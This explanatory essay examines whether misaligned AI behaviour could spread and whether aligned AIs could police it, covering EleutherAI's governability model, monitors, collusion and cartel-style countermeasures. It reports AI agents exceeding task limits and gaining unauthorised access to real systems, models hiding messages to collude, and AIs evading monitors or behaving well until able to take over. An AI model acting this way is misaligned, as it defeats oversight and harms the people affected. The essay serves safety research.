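An instruction keeps spreading if each agent that adopts it persuades, on average, more than one other agent to adopt it before someone removes it. Suppose each agent passes it to 20 others. If 10% of them adopt it, that makes two new adopters per agent, and the number of new adopters doubles with each round of messages. If only 4% adopt it, the average is 0.8, and the instruction dies out. Agents can exchange messages within minutes, so an instruction could spread much faster than copies of an agent that each take an hour to set up.

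The adoption rate among working agents is still very uncertain, and it surely depends on what the message asks for. Text is easier to contain than scattered copies if agents share it through one message board, because an operator can close the board. That would stop much of the spread, although agents that saved the message could still repeat it elsewhere.

### EleutherAI's model of AI that builds AI

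EleutherAI's 2026 model of AI governability combines these routes into a single rate at which uncooperative behaviour reproduces. It tracks labour rather than agents, so if an AI works against human oversight in 5% of its tasks, 5% of its labour counts as uncooperative. Strictly, that labour counts only if the behaviour also tends to make successors behave the same way.

Cooperative labour produces some uncooperative labour through leakage. People and cooperative AI find and fix some of the misbehaviour, while uncooperative AI develops ways to avoid detection.

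A simplified case shows how these quantities interact. Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour, ℓ the leakage and O the share of misbehaviour that gets fixed. Both kinds of labour reproduce equally well, people no longer do a significant part of the work, and a fix turns uncooperative labour into cooperative labour without destroying any. Before any fixes, the uncooperative share of the next generation is q + ℓ(1 − q). Fixes leave a fraction 1 − O of that:

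next q = (1 − O)[q + ℓ(1 − q)]

With O at 0.4 and ℓ at 0.10, a population that starts with 5% uncooperative labour goes to 8.7%, then 10.7%, then 11.8%. The share stops changing when both sides of the equation are equal, at

q = (1 − O)ℓ / [1 − (1 − O)(1 − ℓ)]

| Share of misbehaviour fixed | Long-run share with leakage of 5% | Long-run share with leakage of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
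| 20% | 17% | 29% |
| 40% | 7% | 13% |
| 60% | 3% | 6% |

If no uncooperative labour is fixed, even slight leakage from cooperative to uncooperative labour eventually makes all labour uncooperative, although uncooperative labour grows no faster than cooperative labour. If some is fixed, the eventual uncooperative share does not depend on the starting share.

In the full model, O can change. It depends on a contest between two accumulated stocks:

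observed share = m/(m + e)

Here m is the stock of tools and methods for catching misbehaviour, and e is the stock of ways misbehaviour can go unnoticed. The stock e grows both because uncooperative AI works on evasion and because larger, faster systems are harder to monitor, even when nothing in them is trying to hide.

EleutherAI estimates that developers observe 2.5% of AI labour misbehaving and catch half of all misbehaviour, so it starts the uncooperative share at 5%. Developers have not fixed every problem they know about, so the fixed share is only about 28%. Leakage is 6.2%. EleutherAI assumes that uncooperative labour reproduces just as well as cooperative labour, though Hendrycks would expect it to do better.

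From this start, the uncooperative share rises from 5% to about 25% and stays there. The simplified formula gives only about 14% for the same leakage and fixed share. Most of the difference comes from evasion, because uncooperative labour weakens detection as it grows. Solving EleutherAI's equations for the long run gives a fixed share of about 19% instead of 28%. The full model also assumes that 70% of the labour caught by fixes is lost, for example when a filter blocks an answer, so less returns to the cooperative side.

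Uncooperative AI labour rises slowly in the central run. AI labour matches human labour after about a year, and uncooperative labour passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later. It takes more than another three and a half years to pass 20%. The rise is faster under other plausible settings. Among the simulated futures where uncooperative labour ends above 20%, a quarter pass that level within about five months of AI labour matching human labour.

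### What keeps uncooperative labour below 10%

EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high risk, while admitting that the exact line is somewhat arbitrary. Each of these changes would be enough by itself to keep the central run below it:

| Quantity | Central assumption | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI labour | 6.2% | About half as much |
| Reproduction of uncooperative labour relative to cooperative labour | 1 | Below 0.7 |
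| Advantage of evasion over monitoring | 2 | Below 0.7 |
| Effort spent on monitoring | Today's share of AI development | About three times as much |
| Speed of fixing known misbehaviour | Half in about four months | About six times as fast |

Developers can choose to monitor more or fix faster, whereas the first three rows mostly describe how difficult the problem turns out to be. Developers can only fix what they have observed, so even extremely fast fixing leaves about 8% of labour uncooperative.

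Starting with less uncooperative labour or less leakage from human developers does not lower the uncooperative share in the long run, because AI labour eventually outweighs human labour and the share moves to the same level. If an operator reduced uncooperative behaviour in its agents once and then returned to its old practices, the problem would return.

EleutherAI also varied seven quantities at random within their plausible ranges. The uncooperative share stayed below 10% in 35% of the simulated futures. When reproduction and leakage rates also fluctuated over time, the proportion of futures below that threshold fell to between 20% and 29%. If uncooperative AI gets a temporary opportunity to spread, a temporary setback may not undo the damage.

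A rise in the rate of misbehaviour that developers observe is a reason for alarm. If the observed rate is no higher than today's when AI labour first equals human labour, 60% of futures end below the line, compared with 29% if it is higher. But a low rate is weak evidence of safety, because every good future has a bad counterpart whose observed rate stays within two percentage points of its own.

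### What the model leaves out

EleutherAI acknowledges that several of the numbers rest on little evidence. It has no strong reason for giving evasion an advantage of two rather than ten, and it started from equal reproduction because it lacked good measurements. Its data are compatible with anything from 0.1% to 67% of AI labour being uncooperative today. The estimate of leakage assumes that this share is already stable.

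The model also treats all current misbehaviour as self-reproducing. EleutherAI does not think this is true today but expects it to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduced itself, the long-run share would be about 1.5% instead of 25%. The starting estimate may also be too high, because misbehaviour in Google DeepMind's audits dropped from 2–3% of simulated tasks to fractions of a percent when the scenarios became more natural.

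Another simplification, that fixes never fall on cooperative labour by mistake, works in the opposite direction. In practice, false accusations can outnumber correct ones when misbehaviour is rare. EleutherAI acknowledges that this makes the model poorly suited to estimating the cost of control. The same limitation weakens its suggestion that developers should roughly triple their investment in safety.

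The results are least reliable when uncooperative labour is common, because the model assumes that uncooperative labour never attacks cooperative labour and that cooperative AI never runs out of capacity to fix problems. In the illustrative model, a shortage of enforcers created the tipping point, so a real population with 25% uncooperative labour might not stay at 25%. The results also don't account for how developers could respond by moving resources from growth to safety.

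The table of changes is more useful than the 25% figure because it shows which measurements would matter most. Leakage and relative reproduction are near the top, and both are hard to observe. EleutherAI suggests keeping old models and the conditions they worked in, then auditing them again with better tools. If newer audits stop finding more misbehaviour in an old model, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably close to the rate already found.

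### Programs that evolve to copy and to steal

In EleutherAI's model, the rate at which uncooperative labour reproduces is set in advance. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which replication and cooperation evolve together, using programs far simpler than AI agents. The experiment began with 16,384 programs, each made of 32 random bytes of machine code. In each round, the programs were paired and shared memory, and a program reproduced by writing its own code over its partner's. None were designed to reproduce, but some gained the ability through random changes and interactions.

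Each program receives 24 units of energy per round and spends one on every instruction. The program with more energy is more likely to run the next instruction. A program can steal energy from its partner, but a fifth of what it takes is lost.

Suppose two programs each spend 11 units on copying. If neither steals, each has 13 units left. If one steals 10 units, it ends with 21 and its partner with 3. If both steal 10, each ends with 11. A program therefore ends with more units if it steals, whatever its partner does, but both end with fewer if they both steal than if neither does.

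Thieves nevertheless stayed a minority. When Jha and colleagues varied how much a program could steal at a time, the average share of defectors ranged from 7.5% to 31%, even though partners met at random and could not remember earlier encounters. Thieves drain the energy they need for copying and run more slowly when they meet other thieves, while honest programs build up reserves. In one recorded encounter, an honest program interrupted a thief and overwrote it because it ran faster.

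Wasted energy cannot be the whole explanation, because defectors averaged 21% when three quarters of the stolen energy was lost and 20% when only a twentieth was. Larger thefts did not steadily reduce the defectors' share either. It averaged 31% for thefts of 16 units, 7.5% for 24 and 30% for 64.

A simpler model suggests that whether defectors take over depends on when energy is measured. When two cooperators meet, each gains 2 units of energy. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. When two defectors meet, each loses 0.5. If energy after the encounter determines which of the two replicates, defectors take over, because a defector's gain can let it replicate at once. If energy before the encounter determines it, cooperators take over.

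Jha and colleagues then let the timing evolve too. Cooperators took over when two defectors lost energy or broke even by interacting, and kept a substantial share of the population when two defectors gained energy. This suggests that an operator of AI agents might weaken defectors by deciding before each task which agents may multiply, so that an agent cannot immediately use what it takes from others to make more copies of itself.

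The results depended on how evenly energy was distributed. When some locations received much more than others, populations whose programs met at random lost energy and complexity, while those whose programs met only their neighbours kept both. Jha and colleagues warn that their programs can freely read and rewrite each other's memory, which most computer systems prevent. Even cooperative programs reproduce by overwriting their partners, so "cooperative" here means only that they do not steal energy.

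Jha and colleagues did not test theft in which the thief gains as much as the victim loses, as an AI agent usually would by taking another's processing time. Their programs also could not move elsewhere once they had used up the shared energy. An AI defector that used up one company's machines might move on to another's, as the Cape honeybee clone moves between hives.

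## The argument that aligned AIs can police misaligned ones

No single company can contain a defector that moves to another company's machines. Some researchers hope that the world's aligned AIs could contain it together.

### What the plan's proponents hope for

In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls one version of the plan "AI checks and balances". People would use some AI systems to critique, supervise and even rewrite others. Karnofsky compares the people to an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire adults to run it. The child can't tell honest applicants from schemers, but could perhaps have the applicants assess one another and then check only basic facts.

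Developers would reward Karnofsky's auditors for exposing faults, so the auditors need not be trustworthy by nature. Suppose several AIs search for security holes. A misaligned one might want to keep a hole secret and use it later. But if each AI is rewarded only for finding holes that the others missed, an AI that keeps quiet will score poorly, and another AI may report the hole anyway.

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), the computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that the damage a misaligned AI can do depends on its relative power. He gives the example of North Korea, which might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons but is poor and isolated today because other countries are stronger. On this view, humanity could survive even a misaligned superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, if aligned ones had much more computing power for defence.

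The AI researcher Paul Christiano set out a related idea in 2019, the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, people with aligned AIs can copy any strategy misaligned AIs could use to gain influence. If they start with 99% of the world's resources, they should therefore end up with about 99% of the influence. This amounts to setting the defector advantage to zero in the illustrative model. Leakage would still be a problem. If 1% of cooperators became defectors each day and nobody policed them, a 99% majority would become a minority after 68 days.

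For aligned AIs to contain misaligned ones, six premises have to hold:

1. Most capable AIs are aligned.
2. They can recognise defectors.
3. They will act against them.
4. They will act before defectors multiply too far or do irreversible harm.
5. They will stay honest.
6. Policing will cost little enough to continue.

### Whether most capable AIs are aligned

Anthropic has made a similar argument about its own models. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the company says it is "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with adversarial training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of those models. Each kind of evidence alone makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining them helps less if they could all be wrong for the same reason. For example,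 models that recognise tests could have misled Anthropic about both the earlier generation and the current one. Anthropic lists models' awareness of being tested among the report's limitations.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed the argument. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

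The limited capability of AIs does little to support the plan of having aligned AIs police misaligned ones. AIs that are too weak to cause a catastrophe may also be too weak to prevent one, and their weakness will be less reassuring as they improve.

Better tests would help, but researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game the benchmarks.

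The UK's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with real internet access and without the usual safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. That is 21%, although with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. We can't count these runs as 34 aligned agents and nine misaligned ones, because they all tested the same model, and the same agent may cooperate in one situation and defect in another.

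For everyday work, most of today's agents are probably aligned enough to help with policing. EleutherAI's central estimate, for instance, put only 5% of AI labour on the uncooperative side. Nobody can yet say the same with confidence about rare, high-stakes situations, where policing would matter most.

### A thousand copies are not a thousand independent police

Suppose each of a thousand agents has a 5% chance of being misaligned. If these chances are independent, about 50 agents will be misaligned, and there is practically no chance that they will form a majority. Now suppose all thousand run on one model, and there is a 5% chance that something went wrong in its training. Either all the agents are misaligned or none are. The expected number of misaligned agents is still 50, so an operator who looked only at averages would miss the difference.

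Statisticians have a formula for cases in between. If the failures of n agents have a correlation of ρ, the share that fails varies as much as it would among

n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent agents.

| Correlation between failures | Independent agents that 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |

At a correlation of 0.1, even a million agents are worth only ten independent ones, so adding more copies soon stops helping.

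The illustrative model assumes steady leakage. An average leakage of 1% a day could mean that ten agents in a thousand become defectors every day, which leaves about 3.5% defectors in the long run. It could also mean that no agents defect on most days but, once every hundred days on average, all of them defect together, leaving no cooperators to police them.

Cells in a body also share nearly all their genes, but most cancer-causing mutations begin in a single cell, and its neighbours still work normally. A fault in a model's training is more like an inherited mutation, which every cell carries.

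A hidden fault may also need a trigger, such as a misleading message or a software update that reaches all the agents at once. Karnofsky uses the name "King Lear problem" for a case where developers cannot safely test the trigger. In Shakespeare's play, Lear divides his kingdom among his daughters based on how they treat him while he still has power. AIs might similarly behave well while people are in control and stop once they could take over. If the AIs share that disposition and all get the opportunity at once, the ones policing the others will defect too.

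Barak's comparison with the present balance between countries assumes that AIs will be at least somewhat independent. A commenter on *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* objected that AIs would be much more uniform than humans, because the most powerful AI can copy itself until it occupies most of the available computers. If developers failed to align them, different AIs would probably be misaligned for the same reason.

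### Using different models

The obvious remedy is to use more than one model. Suppose an operator divides its agents equally among three models, each with an independent 5% chance of a training fault. The chance that at least one model is faulty rises from 5% to 14%. But if only one is faulty, a third of the agents defect, which is well below the illustrative model's tipping point of 56%, so the others can contain them. A takeover requires at least two faulty models, and the chance of that is 0.7%, about a seventh of the 5% chance with a single model.

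This calculation leaves out faults the models share. If there is also a 2% chance that all three learned the same bad habit, for example from the same text, the risk of a takeover stays at 2% or more no matter how many models the operator adds. Goel and colleagues found that capable models from different developers make similar mistakes, which suggests that such faults are a real concern.

Variety also has drawbacks. The operator has to test and maintain several models, some weaker than the best one available, and each gives attackers another system to exploit. Using a different model only for the monitors would be cheaper. But if the main model were faulty, a few monitors would face nearly all the other agents, and they could succeed only if they had the power to shut those agents down. Variety is probably still worthwhile when the agents control something important, provided that the operator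 measures how different the models really are.

### Recognising defectors

Barak thinks detection favours defenders more than refusal does. Someone who wants an AI's help with a weapon needs it to comply only once, but has to avoid detection on every attempt. If a defector needs 50 harmful steps and a monitor has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the defector has about an 8% chance of finishing unnoticed. However, this assumes that the monitor's chance of noticing each step is independent of the others. If the monitor has a blind spot, the defector can exploit it at every step.

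Barak also points out that a monitor can raise suspicions more freely than a model can refuse requests, because investigating an innocent user doesn't make the product worse. When defectors are rare, most of these suspicions will be false, so the investigations must use few resources and must not harm the people or agents under suspicion.

AI monitors can work on a very large scale. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for security tests in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. A scan of roughly 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

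This is good evidence that monitors can find known kinds of misconduct in a very large body of records, but weaker evidence that nothing else went wrong. Claude was checking the work of other Claude models, and the first scan would have missed misconduct that left no sign of internet access. Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, which led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

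A defector that hides well enough looks exactly like a cooperator. Karnofsky compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping because he hid his own so well. Researchers might get around this by reading an AI's internal workings directly, perhaps with other AIs doing the analysis. If transformative AI is less than a decade away, Karnofsky gives researchers about even odds of learning to detect deception and unintended aims this way before it arrives.

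Barak doubts that such methods will become reliable enough for monitoring but does not think alignment depends on them. People already control companies and software they don't fully understand by checking that they meet specifications. These checks work well for faults that appear in ordinary behaviour, but they are less reassuring about an agent that meets every specification while it waits for an opportunity to defect.

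### Whether aligned AIs would act

An agent can also notice a defector and do nothing. In July 2026, hardly any of OpenAI's agents considered telling a person about the attack on Hugging Face. In Zhang's experiments, however, some agents warned their teammates without being asked.

Alignment itself may make AIs hesitate where a defector would not. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that cautious people would not let their AIs do some of the things that stopping an out-of-control AI might require, such as breaking into other people's computers.

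Barak's own view of alignment has the same drawback. Barak wants AIs to follow written specifications and leave it to people to change or break the rules, so an AI that followed its specification closely would police others only if the specification told it to. Barak acknowledges that this view excludes an AI version of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm.

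Developers could include policing in the specification. For example, a rule that agents must report stolen passwords would remove the conflict between obeying and intervening. After the July incident, OpenAI began building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions and to stay within their original task despite "persuasive peers". This should keep more agents out of an attack. But an agent that only stays out leaves the attackers free to continue, and Song and colleagues' simulations suggest that honest agents that never challenge anyone can make deception more profitable.

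Policing would be much harder to authorise across companies. An agent can fairly easily report another agent to the operator they share. If the defector is on another company's servers or on thousands of hijacked television boxes, somebody has to identify the owners and get their permission or a court order. Governments could agree on faster procedures in advance, but a general licence for AIs to enter other people's computers would be dangerous if some of the AIs doing the policing were misaligned.

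### Acting in time

Within one company, AI monitors can keep up with the agents they watch. OpenAI uses models to read other models' written reasoning. It found that its current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It had not been running such monitors on that test, but now requires them for tests of comparably capable models that can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI eventually wants the system to shut down agents automatically in severe cases. This is close to having AIs police AIs, though people still choose the monitors and decide what the monitors may do.

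If a defector's copies double every six hours, a 30-minute delay increases their number by only 6%. The longest delays come before anyone understands that there is a problem. One OpenAI team noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to an outage in July did not know how significant this was. Anthropic found one of its four incidents in August, about seven months after it happened, which would be far too late if the defector were copying itself.

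### When a single success is irreversible

Policing in insects and bodies evolved through many failures, because the colonies and animals that survived left more descendants. Humanity could not learn this way from a catastrophe from which it could not recover. If a thousand honeybee colonies each have a 0.1% chance of collapsing because of defectors, on average one collapses and 999 survive. If misaligned AIs make a thousand independent attempts at an unrecoverable catastrophe, each with a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%.

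Barak notes that airlines took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre flown by a factor of about 100, and doesn't expect AI developers to have that long. Airlines also had many crashes to learn from. AI developers can learn from small incidents, but these may not resemble the catastrophe they need to prevent.

Attackers may also have an advantage over equally capable defenders. Byrnes argued that out-of-control AIs could do enormous damage by methods that aligned AIs could not use in return. A war, a pandemic or a famine harms people much more than it harms software. A misaligned AI could therefore threaten people with one, while people would gain little from making the same threat against it. The strategy-stealing assumption fails in such cases, and Christiano himself discussed several ways it could fail.

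The size of this advantage determines how many defectors are too many. Suppose that a unit of computing power is k times as useful to an attacker as to a defender. If every cooperator devotes all its computing power to defence, and every defector devotes all of its own to attack, defenders have the upper hand only while defectors make up less than

1/(1 + k)

of the population.

| Attacker's advantage (k) | Share of defectors that defenders can match |
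|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

The 3.5% share of defectors that remains in the illustrative model would be tolerable with k up to about 28 if cooperators spent all their computing power on defence. But cooperators also have other work to do, and if they spent only 5% of their computing power on defence, a 3.5% share would be too high once k exceeded about 1.4. A low and stable share of defectors is therefore not enough to keep people safe.

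Barak expects the attackers' advantage to have limits. Very large attacks may be disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. In surprise attacks such as Pearl Harbor and 9/11, better intelligence might have helped the defenders most. If aligned superintelligences dominate, they should be the first to discover any dangerous technology, which would give people time to prepare.

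How much that helps depends on how long preparation takes. Aligned AIs could write a patch for a software flaw in minutes, but protecting people from a new disease may take months of testing and manufacturing even if the AIs design a vaccine in a day. Barak's argument is therefore more convincing for attacks on computers than for attacks on people. It also assumes that defenders act on what they learn, which governments often fail to do before a disaster.

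### Whether the police would join the defectors

In 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people could not keep control by setting superintelligent AIs against one another. In his view, AIs with different goals could still do better by cooperating with each other and excluding humanity. They might understand each other's code well enough to know who would keep a promise, while people could neither verify such promises nor make equally credible ones. The AI police and the AI defectors would then behave much like a single agent.

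Eric Drexler, who writes about AI safety, argued in 2019 that collusion is not inevitable and that its likelihood depends on conditions people can influence. Colluding is harder for AIs that are numerous, know different things, do different jobs, cannot communicate freely and don't remember earlier encounters. A plot to deceive people also depends on everyone who could expose it staying silent, so one honest AI may be enough to stop it.

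The two sides disagree about whether AI auditors would decide independently, and a small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an auditor gains 10 by exposing a plot, or 100 if it keeps quiet and the plot succeeds. Keeping quiet is the better choice only if the plot has more than a 10% chance of success. Suppose also that there are 30 other auditors, each with a 90% chance of keeping quiet, and that the plot succeeds only if they all do. If they decide independently, the plot has a 4% chance of success, so the auditor does better by reporting it. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 90%, and the auditor does better by keeping quiet.

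Drexler's measures are meant to keep the auditors independent. Yudkowsky argues that AIs intelligent enough to predict one another would not be independent, even if different companies built them. Karnofsky finds merit in both positions. He suggests using a varied group of AIs, including some less capable ones, so that a powerful deceiver would have to fool all of them. But he worries that AIs may eventually coordinate so well that using one to supervise another becomes hopeless.

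AIs do not need to be superintelligent to collude. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites simulations in which simple pricing programs learned to keep prices high without communicating, and research in which language models hid messages to each other in ordinary text. In another experiment it cites, greater variety among language-model agents reduced collusion. These results support Drexler's claim that collusion depends on conditions, at least for present systems. They do not establish what AIs far more capable than those tested would do, so Drexler's measures may work for some time and then fail with little warning.

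### What people have learned from fighting cartels

People have long experience with groups whose members secretly agree to break the rules. Idowu and colleagues surveyed the measures regulators use against such groups and considered how operators could adapt them for AI agents.

| Measure | Example among people | Version for AI agents | A serious difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The EU fined truck makers €2.93 billion in 2016 | Lower scores, fewer tools or exclusion | A banned agent can return as a slightly altered copy |
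| Leniency | The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing the cartel | Immunity for the first agent to confess | Agents could take turns colluding and confessing |
| Monitoring | Regulators search bids for suspicious patterns | Full logs, overseer agents and random audits | Similar agents may act alike without colluding |
| Market design | Buyers ask for sealed bids instead of holding open auctions | Less communication and fewer repeated encounters | The same limits hinder useful teamwork |
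| Governance | Agencies rotate their staff | Rotating overseers, gradual release and human shutdown | People cannot review millions of interactions a day |

Leniency undermines trust between colluders more directly than any other measure. If only the first to confess escapes punishment, each has a reason to confess before the others do. Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing programs, in which a seller that breaks from a cartel by cutting its price is guaranteed an income if the others retaliate by cutting theirs. Every seller then wants to cut its price first, so the cartel should collapse without the regulator paying anyone.

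Confession works less well if the agents never made an agreement. Two copies of one model may protect each other because training gave them the same habit, so neither would have a plan to reveal. Punishment may also not deter an agent that expects to be deleted after its task anyway, whereas a human executive cannot escape a prison sentence by becoming a new person.

Some of the measures also interfere with each other. Limits on communication make secret agreements harder, but they can prevent an honest agent from reporting one. Changing agents' identities frequently stops them from forming lasting partnerships, but it erases the reputations that sanctions depend on. An operator could avoid this by hiding identities from the agents while keeping its own record of them.

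Sanctions have worked in at least one simulation. Idowu and colleagues report that collusion among simple pricing programs fell almost to zero when researchers penalised prices above the market average. The researchers knew exactly what collusion would look like, but operators of general-purpose agents usually will not, and agents may learn to avoid whichever patterns bring a penalty. The human measures look most useful against AIs whose abilities are close to those of their overseers.

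### Whether policing would stay affordable

Barak proposes always devoting a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety research, monitoring and repairing damage. The share could be small if filters that use little computing power handled most of the monitoring. In Anthropic's large search, Claude had to review only about one transcript in 52. If reviewing a transcript takes as much computing power as writing it, Claude's review adds about 2% to the computing power used to write the transcripts.

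But a filter can run on little computing power only if it has a known target, and Barak thinks monitoring may eventually need more computing power than the work itself. If cooperators used half their resources for monitoring, defectors would gain the same advantage as when cooperators give half their earnings to people. Policing would have to be strong enough to overcome that advantage.

Companies do make large sacrifices after a scare. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold after the July incident, and Cotra notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. But companies would still be tempted to cut their monitoring budgets after several quiet years, particularly if competitors spent less. Even Anthropic's large search found only the four incidents the company already knew about.
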